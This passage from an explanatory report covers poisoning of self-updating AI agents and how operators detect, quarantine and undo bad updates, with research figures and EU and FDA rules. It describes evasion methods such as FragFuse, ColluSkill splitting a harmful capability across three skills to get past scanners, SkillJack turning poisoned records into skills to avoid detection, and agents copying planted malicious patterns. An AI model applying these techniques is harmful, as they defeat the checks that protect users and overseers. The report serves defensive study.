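Removing harmful material before a system learns from it would stop crude attacks, but developers would still need much of this testing because examples that look harmless can still teach harmful behaviour. Filtering didn't stop a preference for owls from passing between models through lists of numbers, and it can't add the refusals that are missing from an agent's memories of harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring what share of its refusals, failures and corrections an agent keeps when it chooses what to learn from. A low share would be an early warning that it is keeping only its successes.

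Attacks can also split harmful material into parts. Chen and colleagues describe FragFuse, which stores fragments whose forbidden meaning appears only when the agent puts them together. ColluSkill spreads a harmful capability over three skills that look acceptable separately. Its chains of skills got past six scanners 96% of the time on average, although the attacker could use feedback from those scanners. For one scanner, checking each new skill together with those already installed cut the attack's success rate from 69.0% to 22.5%.

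Converting material from one form to another can remove the evidence that a filter detects. When SkillJack turned poisoned task records into skills, the detection rate fell from 98.5% for the records to 11.4% for the skills. Developers should therefore test the updated system's behaviour as well as the data that went into it.

### Holding updates back and undoing them

An alarm is much more useful if the operator can find and reverse the update that caused it. To do that, the operator needs a record of which conversation, web page or earlier memory each stored item came from, and who wrote it. Such records can also prevent harm. In an experiment called AuthMem-Bench, which Chen and colleagues discuss, labelling each memory with its source's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero in 350 pairs of cases. The agent completed about 40% of authorised tasks with or without the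 labels.

Quarantine keeps an update out of use until it passes a check. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes two systems that do this for memory. MemTX keeps new memories separate at first and blocks irreversible actions while the agent is relying on those memories. MemTxn accepts an update only if the evidence it cites contains the value being saved. Both systems might still accept a false lesson that comes from a real source.

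Another kind of check tests whether several independent sources support an update. Chen and colleagues report that one such check blocked all 25 poisoned skills in a small test, but coordinated attackers could pose as independent sources. In the online shop, two hundred fraudulent accounts might look like separate, satisfied customers.

Rolling back a model's weights means loading an old checkpoint, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The operator has to choose a checkpoint from before the problem began. The last one that passed its test may already have the problem, because a test with a 74% detection rate misses 26% of cases.

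An operator can in principle remove only the bad material from an agent's memory, but the agent may have already used that material to create other things. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, EVOMAL, in which agents copied a malicious pattern from eight planted skills into between 31 and 64 new skills, depending on the model. Deleting the original eight would have left the new ones in place. In SkillJack, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills survived the deletion of the source records.

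In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced a source in existing memory systems and counted how many of the affected items, including summaries, saved results and skills, the agent could still use. In six systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of these items remained usable. The researchers' own method uses records of where each item came from to withdraw everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from valid material. With complete records, none of the affected items stayed in use.

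That perfect score follows from the design, since the method withdraws everything that the records connect to the source. What happens with incomplete records is more informative. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items escaped. Removing 0.5%, 2% and 5% let through 8.6%, 34.2% and 61.8%. These figures are close to what would happen if finding each item depended on about 19 links and the loss of any one hid it. If a share $q$ of links is missing, the share of items that escapes would then be

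$$1-(1-q)^{19}$$

which gives 17.4% for a loss of 1%. So records that are 99% complete can still leave a serious gap.

In tests with software tools, rebuilding restored only 22% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45% after a correction. Some agents had also updated their weights using the withdrawn material. These agents needed both kinds of repair, because repairing only the weights left 83% of later actions relying on withdrawn information, and repairing only the stored items left the weights almost unchanged.

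*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method meant to preserve more of the agent's work. The method traces which claims and actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps those with independent support, and repeats only the steps needed to correct the answer. In 150 test cases, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also kept all the harmless memories. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method. A correct answer immediately after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the cause is gone.

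The method can't identify the faulty memory itself, and it relies on the agent having recorded how each step depended on earlier ones. It also can't undo actions outside the agent, such as a refund the customer has already spent.

Few studies go even this far. In their October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence that repairs completely remove bad lessons once an agent has built others on them. They compared 12 groups of evaluations in more detail. None fully tested whether an agent could return to a safe earlier state or whether a deletion had removed all of an item's influence. Two groups partly tested the first, and two the second. The 12 groups were a selection, so they don't show exactly how rare such tests are. Chen and colleagues recommend letting a repaired agent continue learning for a set number of updates and then repeating the original safety tests.

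### What regulators require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and credit scoring. If such a system continues to learn after its release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The article also requires protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate.

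These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The manufacturer of a medical AI device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

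Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The manufacturer sets the passing score in advance and should not release a change that misses it. The plan can include automatic updates, so a person need not approve each one.

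Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that a high-risk system undergoes as it learns don't trigger a new assessment if the developer specified them in the original one. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum number of test cases or a maximum failure rate for all systems. Developers have to propose and justify those figures, so a plan with 100 test cases could look much like one with 400 but miss far more problems.
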